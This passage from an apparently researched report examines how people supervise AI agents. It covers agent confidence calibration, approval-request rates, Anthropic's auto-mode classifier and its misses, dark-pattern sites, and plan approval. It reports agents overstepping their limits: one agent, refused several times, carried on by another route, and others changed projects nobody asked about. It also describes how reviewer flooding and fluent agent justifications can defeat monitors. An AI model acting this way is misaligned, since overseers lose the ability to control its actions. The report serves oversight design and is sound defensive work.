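| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the run, but they fell about as much when the attempt was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, so the drop was almost useless to a supervisor as a sign of trouble. The models' confidence then seemed to recover when they saw the finished code. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45 per cent chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing an exact name inside the Chromium browser. An agent that saw the completed code, which was wrong, found the logic sound and gave 82 per cent.

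Across the three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after it (an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example). The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. Still, like these models, people who judged Magentic-UI's wrong answers accepted results whose process looked reasonable.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident, including on 1,140 short Python tasks. In longer tasks, they asked the working agent for its confidence after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5. The studies used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent judge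 the run, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. An agent may be less likely to doubt an approach while it is still pursuing it.

Newer results do not suggest that better timing would make an agent's stated confidence reliable early in a run. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks gave an average confidence of 77 per cent but went on to succeed in 31 per cent of them. By the end, their average confidence had dropped to 65 per cent. The researchers tried three ways of asking, including a separate question after each step, and with all of them confidence predicted failure poorly early in the run and much better towards its end. A supervisor who wants to stop a failing run early would therefore get the warning after most of the time and money had been spent.

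Task difficulty accounts for part of these large gaps. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. Kaddour and colleagues chose a benchmark on which models mostly failed, which left much room for overconfidence. The same agent might be underconfident on a shop owner's routine jobs. Supervisors therefore can't correct an agent's confidence on one kind of task by subtracting a gap measured on another, and they need figures from their own work. Barkan and colleagues cite a comparison in which models usually predicted their own accuracy on trivia and similar questions at least as well as people predicted theirs, so people are not obviously better judges of themselves.

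### Better estimates

Kaddour and colleagues found that a reviewing agent's confidence was somewhat more accurate when they told it to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct. In one case, a fix to a library catalogue turned out to fail. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line addition and was 85 per cent confident in it. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave out the new field, and was only 25 per cent confident. Bug-hunting reviews cost 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary ones.

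The improvement may have come partly from lower estimates overall rather than a better ability to tell good code from bad. With GPT-5.2-Codex, bug-hunting lowered the estimates for good and bad code by nearly the same amount, and a supervisor could get a similar result by subtracting a constant from every estimate. With the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad code, though the difference was not statistically reliable.

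Software can also correct the agent's confidence estimates afterwards, using past results to learn how often the agent succeeded when it stated 90 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, such a correction nearly eliminated the calibration error. But it cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the order of the estimates the same. If an agent barely distinguishes the tasks it will fail from those it will solve, the corrected display will show something close to its average success rate for almost every task. That figure is accurate on average, and it may persuade a supervisor to check everything, but it won't help them choose what to check first.

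A supervisor cannot rely on agreement among several models. Before the work began, the three models in Kaddour's study agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87 per cent of cases, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. When asked to look for problems, the models agreed in 44 per cent of cases and were right in 38 per cent of those.

Training goes further, because it can change what the agent notices as well as how it reports. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has an agent attempt each task several times and give its confidence at every step, then rewards confidence that matched the eventual result. The reward uses a scoring rule of the same family as the Brier score, under which an agent does best by reporting its true chance of success. This turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal in all the environments the researchers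 tried, so the poor early predictions in *Last Step Matters* may reflect how developers have trained models so far rather than a permanent limit.

This method needs tasks with a clear result. A test can show whether a program works, and training can reward an agent for predicting that result, but nobody records whether a completed deletion also annoyed 380 customers. The experiments with coding agents likewise count a task as a success when the code passes its tests, so they measure uncertainty about success but not about side effects.

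### What people and agents do with the numbers

Overconfidence leads agents to make poor decisions. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They picked the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. Taking every job would earn nothing on average, so a model had to decline jobs it was likely to fail to make a profit. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so many accepted too many jobs. After seeing some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Many supervision designs rely on the agent to ask for help when it is unsure, and an overconfident agent will ask too rarely.

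Supervisors who sort work by confidence face the same difficulty. Suppose a team merges any code that the reviewing agent rates at 70 per cent or higher and has a person check the rest. In Kaddour's experiment, this rule would have let through 72 per cent of the failed attempts after an ordinary review and 45 per cent after a bug-hunting review. A confidence score can save the team time only if it keeps most failures out of the unchecked code, and the team can find that out only by checking a sample of the code it approved.

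Researchers know less about how people respond to an agent's uncertainty than about the uncertainty itself. In the experiment by Park, Deng and colleagues on moral judgements, people reported errors somewhat more often when a model's reasoning contained words such as "might" than when it sounded certain. But such words help only if the model uses them where it is likely to be wrong. If every sentence contains "might", the reader has no reason to check one more closely than another.

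A numerical confidence rating is more precise but easier to misread near the top of the scale. A count such as "13 of the last 20 similar jobs succeeded" avoids part of this problem, because it comes from past results rather than the model's estimate of its own reliability, and it shows how little evidence there is. However, it is hard to decide which past jobs were similar.

A supervisor can't tell from a confidence word or number where to look. The question marks in Grunde-McLaughlin's specification came closer to showing this, but they depended on the agent's own account, in which the agent could record a guess as a finding. A fixed rule doesn't depend on that account. For example, ordinary software can set aside every pair of the shop owner's records in which the first names differ, so that the owner, who probably knows some of the families, can review them.

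## Do approval requests work like the plan choices drone operators were given?

If software sets aside every pair of records with different first names, the shop owner has to decide whether to allow each deletion. These approval requests differ from the plans that drone operators chose between, although the operator research seems encouraging because transparency helped most when people judged an agent's proposals. People grant nearly all approval requests, but they push back much more often when an agent shows them a whole plan.

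### A yes or no instead of two plans

The table compares the plan-choice experiments with the requests that software agents usually make.

| | Drone operators' plan choices | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | A plan for a whole mission | Usually one action, such as a command |
| The alternative | A second plan | Refusal |
| Criteria | A few, the same every time, such as speed and coverage | Whatever the person wanted, often only partly stated |
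| Wrong proposals | Between a quarter and three eighths | Probably a few in a hundred at most |
| Feedback | After every mission in some experiments | Seldom |

A drone operator who sees that Plan A covers more ground and Plan B arrives sooner knows the choice is between coverage and speed. A request to delete 380 records contains only one plan, so the shop owner has to think of the alternatives, such as marking the records inactive.

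The effect of a refusal is also unclear. An operator who rejected Plan A got Plan B, but an agent that meets a refusal may look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the limits they had set.

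The most important difference may be that bad approval requests are rare. Drone operators saw a wrong plan every few missions, so they had a reason to keep checking, but someone who approves every request without reading it will nearly always be right.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approvals when bad requests were common. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The share of bad proposals was about the same in Mercado's drone experiment. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of the overreach, close to the 55 per cent of wrong plans that Mercado's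 participants rejected with the plainest display.

The 59.6 per cent figure may slightly understate how well this group did, because 30 of the 34 people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that item, they stopped 68 per cent. But 12 of the 34 also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this, because answering all 18 requests took less than two and a half minutes on average.

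### Nearly everyone says yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of its coding agent's approval requests in daily use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent.

Many people switch the requests off. According to the August figures, 62 per cent of users had at some point run Claude Code without requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests off. CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, reports in a summary of Anthropic's research that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising, but by stepping in when something looked wrong rather than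 checking each action.

A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests concern harmless commands. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

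The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a bad command could not harm anything they cared about. People protecting their own files may well do better than 13.6 per cent. The low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since they were the same throughout. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check called auto mode.

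Auto mode uses a classifier, a language model that judges each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. A person who checked everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

### An hour of requests

Suppose an agent makes 120 requests in a working day, two of which would cause harm if approved. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes an hour. Someone who approves them all without reading them saves that hour and makes the right decision on 118 of them.

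The hour buys rather little if the person is no more careful than Anthropic's testers. Assume a refusal rate of 17 per cent for harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5 per cent among the other 70. The average is then 10 per cent:

(50 × 17% + 70 × 5%) ÷ 120 = 10%

If two requests a day are harmful, the person stops about one every five days, after five hours of reviewing. Those hours assume 30 seconds per request, but Yan's participants took about eight. At that pace, a day's 120 requests would take 16 minutes.

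If the software asks only about the 15 riskiest actions, the person can answer every request in seven and a half minutes, while still fresh. If both harmful actions are among the 15, the person stops 17 per cent of them instead of 10. The shorter list does at least as well as the full one if it contains at least about six in ten of the harmful actions (10 ÷ 17). If the person still spends an hour, each request gets four minutes, enough to open the file or look at the records.

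The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 105 actions. Almost any list of risky actions would include deleting 380 records, but it might not include changing 380 customers' status to "inactive." Yet the shop's mailing program could treat that change as closing their accounts and send the same emails.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument in general terms. It treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that sending the reviewer too many actions can reduce safety. It also considers an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests so that a harmful one slips through, and concludes that the software must limit how many requests it sends.

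### Who picks the fifteen?

Users could choose for themselves by setting rules in advance. In one of Yan's groups, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent asked.

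The people who had written rules approved 133 of the 199 requests that went beyond the task, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps having set the rules made participants feel protected, or made each request seem more legitimate. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, and its members saw only the requests that their own rules produced. Even so, the result does not support the idea that people supervise better once they have written the rules.

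A model can instead choose which actions need a person's approval. In Yan's third group, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still blocked only 54 per cent of the overreach. Shortening the list saves time and may prevent fatigue, but it doesn't make people better at recognising a bad request.

Models also miss unwanted actions. Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of a test set of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Yan's participants made a similar error when they allowed an action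 that was related to the task but that nobody had requested.

OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests by Codex to act outside its sandbox, the closed-off workspace where an agent may act freely. At that rate, it would reject about one of the 120 requests. This would save the user nearly all the effort of reviewing them, but the approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer rejected the right one.

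### What approvers look at

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48 per cent of the 107 people who answered questions on permissions said that they read requests carefully. A third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. Some said they looked only at particular parts, such as the file concerned (32 per cent) or the command or title (25 per cent). These answers are self-reported, so people may have overstated how carefully they read.

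Of the respondents, 77 per cent paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent paid more attention to unexpected requests. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained why people switch requests off: "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Interviewees also considered whether the agent was doing what they had asked. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Every change was within its permissions, so an approval request covering only write access to the workspace would not have helped. The researchers conclude that software should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may approve requests because they are tired. According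 to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, so a hurried approval can also cover later actions of the same type.

### A trap on the page

A web page can be designed to make an action look harmless. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a confusingly worded question. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings of its runs. They could let a recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

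Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 sites, equally often on four and less often on two. The average avoidance rate was 85 per cent in supervised runs and 72 per cent for people working alone. People supervising the agent often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Ending the task protected them even when they had not noticed the trick, but they lost nothing by quitting in the experiment, whereas a real customer would still need the purchase or booking.

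The results are less reassuring when split by site. Tang and colleagues also ran the same agent by itself, and it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation 98 per cent of the time on average on those 11 sites, but 54 per cent on the five where the agent tended to ask. People working alone avoided it 33 per cent of the time on those five. The agent was good at recognising where it needed a decision, but the person often made the wrong one. The rates for individual sites are rough because each condition had only about 11 people per site.

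Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected or the tab it had opened. In 66 per cent of supervised tasks, people reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Thirteen people said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that an approval request should not only ask for a yes or no, but also show which parts of the page the agent read and which options it considered.

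### Approving the plan

People treat plans differently from single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents and 3 per cent of its individual requests. The 39 per cent shows that people engage with plans, and there is no similar evidence for most individual requests. It doesn't measure errors caught, because a user may send back a sound plan to improve it.

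Several things could explain the difference. Users usually see a plan just after describing the task, while it is still in mind, whereas approval requests interrupt whatever they are doing later. A plan also describes the work in terms the user can judge. The shop owner may not understand a database command but can see that a plan to delete records before making a backup has the steps in the wrong order. Plans are also easy to revise because the agent has not started.

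*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people supervised agents on the live web under four strategies. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

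These results suggest that plans do more to prevent problems than to help people handle them. Whether people intervened also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. Approving a plan in advance doesn't alert an owner when such a moment arrives.

Zhu and Cai also point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. For example, the person may approve "Delete the duplicates from the test copy," which is a sensible step, and the agent may then run the command on the live database. Dhanorkar's interviews showed that some developers already assume an agent followed the plan they read.

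A plan can guard against this if it includes limits that ordinary software can enforce. The shop owner might approve a plan to delete at most 400 records, only from the customer table and only after a new backup. The agent could then delete 380 records without asking again, but a command to delete 4,000, or to touch the orders, would trigger an approval request. Such requests would be rare, and each would mean the agent had tried to go outside the plan. The limits still wouldn't reveal that some of the 380 records belong to different people.

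There is also a case for checks between the plan and the end of the run, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment in which 39 of the 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result. In their security review, Chen and colleagues recommend a preview of the plan, then confirmation only of steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. Low-risk browsing would need only a log and a check afterwards. This proposal is untested, but it fits the evidence on attention better than an approval request for every command.

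Designers could also make approval more like the drone experiments by having the agent offer two plans. One participant in Tang's study asked for something similar: "Tell me what are the top 3 choices, so I can make a decision". The shop owner might choose between deleting the duplicates and marking them inactive. The second plan would only help if it were a real alternative, since an obviously worse one would make the plan the agent recommends look better.

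### What a request should contain

The SAT levels can serve as a checklist for the requests that remain.

| Level | What to show | In the shop owner's case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact action and its target, beside the user's own instruction | Delete 380 of 12,400 records from the live database; "remove duplicates" | Approvers look for the file and the command, but Yan's participants had a clear description and still allowed much of the overreach |
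| 2 | The reason, with the evidence behind it | The matching rule, and pairs with different first names side by side | Reasons helped drone operators judge plans; untested in approval requests |
| 3 | What will change, what nobody can undo, and what the agent has not checked | Restoring the backup would erase today's orders; no check of other programs that use the records | Uncertainty helped drone operators reject wrong plans; approvers say that they consider reversibility |

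Yan gave every group the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The experiment therefore shows roughly how well people do with Level 1 alone, but not whether the other levels would help. Testing that would require comparing the same requests with and without reasons and consequences, with bad requests as rare as they are in practice.

An approval request should show the user's instruction beside the action because many bad requests are for reasonable actions that the user never asked for. Anthropic found this with its classifier. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things the user had plainly requested. The version in use is also given the user's messages.

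Level 2 needs the most care, because the agent usually writes the reason in a request to explain an action it has already chosen. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier sees a session, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the company tried including those messages along with the results of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on the cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. People may react differently from a classifier, but a fluent justification could plausibly mislead both. Showing the matching rule and the records it selects is safer than showing the agent's argument for deleting them.

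For Level 3, the most useful part of an approval request may be the information about recovery. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that a request state whether an action can be undone and how, with a stronger warning if it can't. The request must also come before the action because, as Zhu and Cai note, asking after an irreversible action only notifies the user.

Finally, the person needs better answers than "allow" and "deny". The interviewee whose agent found another route could not say whether they objected to one command or to the whole approach. The shop owner's request could offer four answers: delete all 380, delete only the pairs with matching first names, skip this deletion, or delete no customer records at all. The software, not the agent, should enforce the last answer for the rest of the job.
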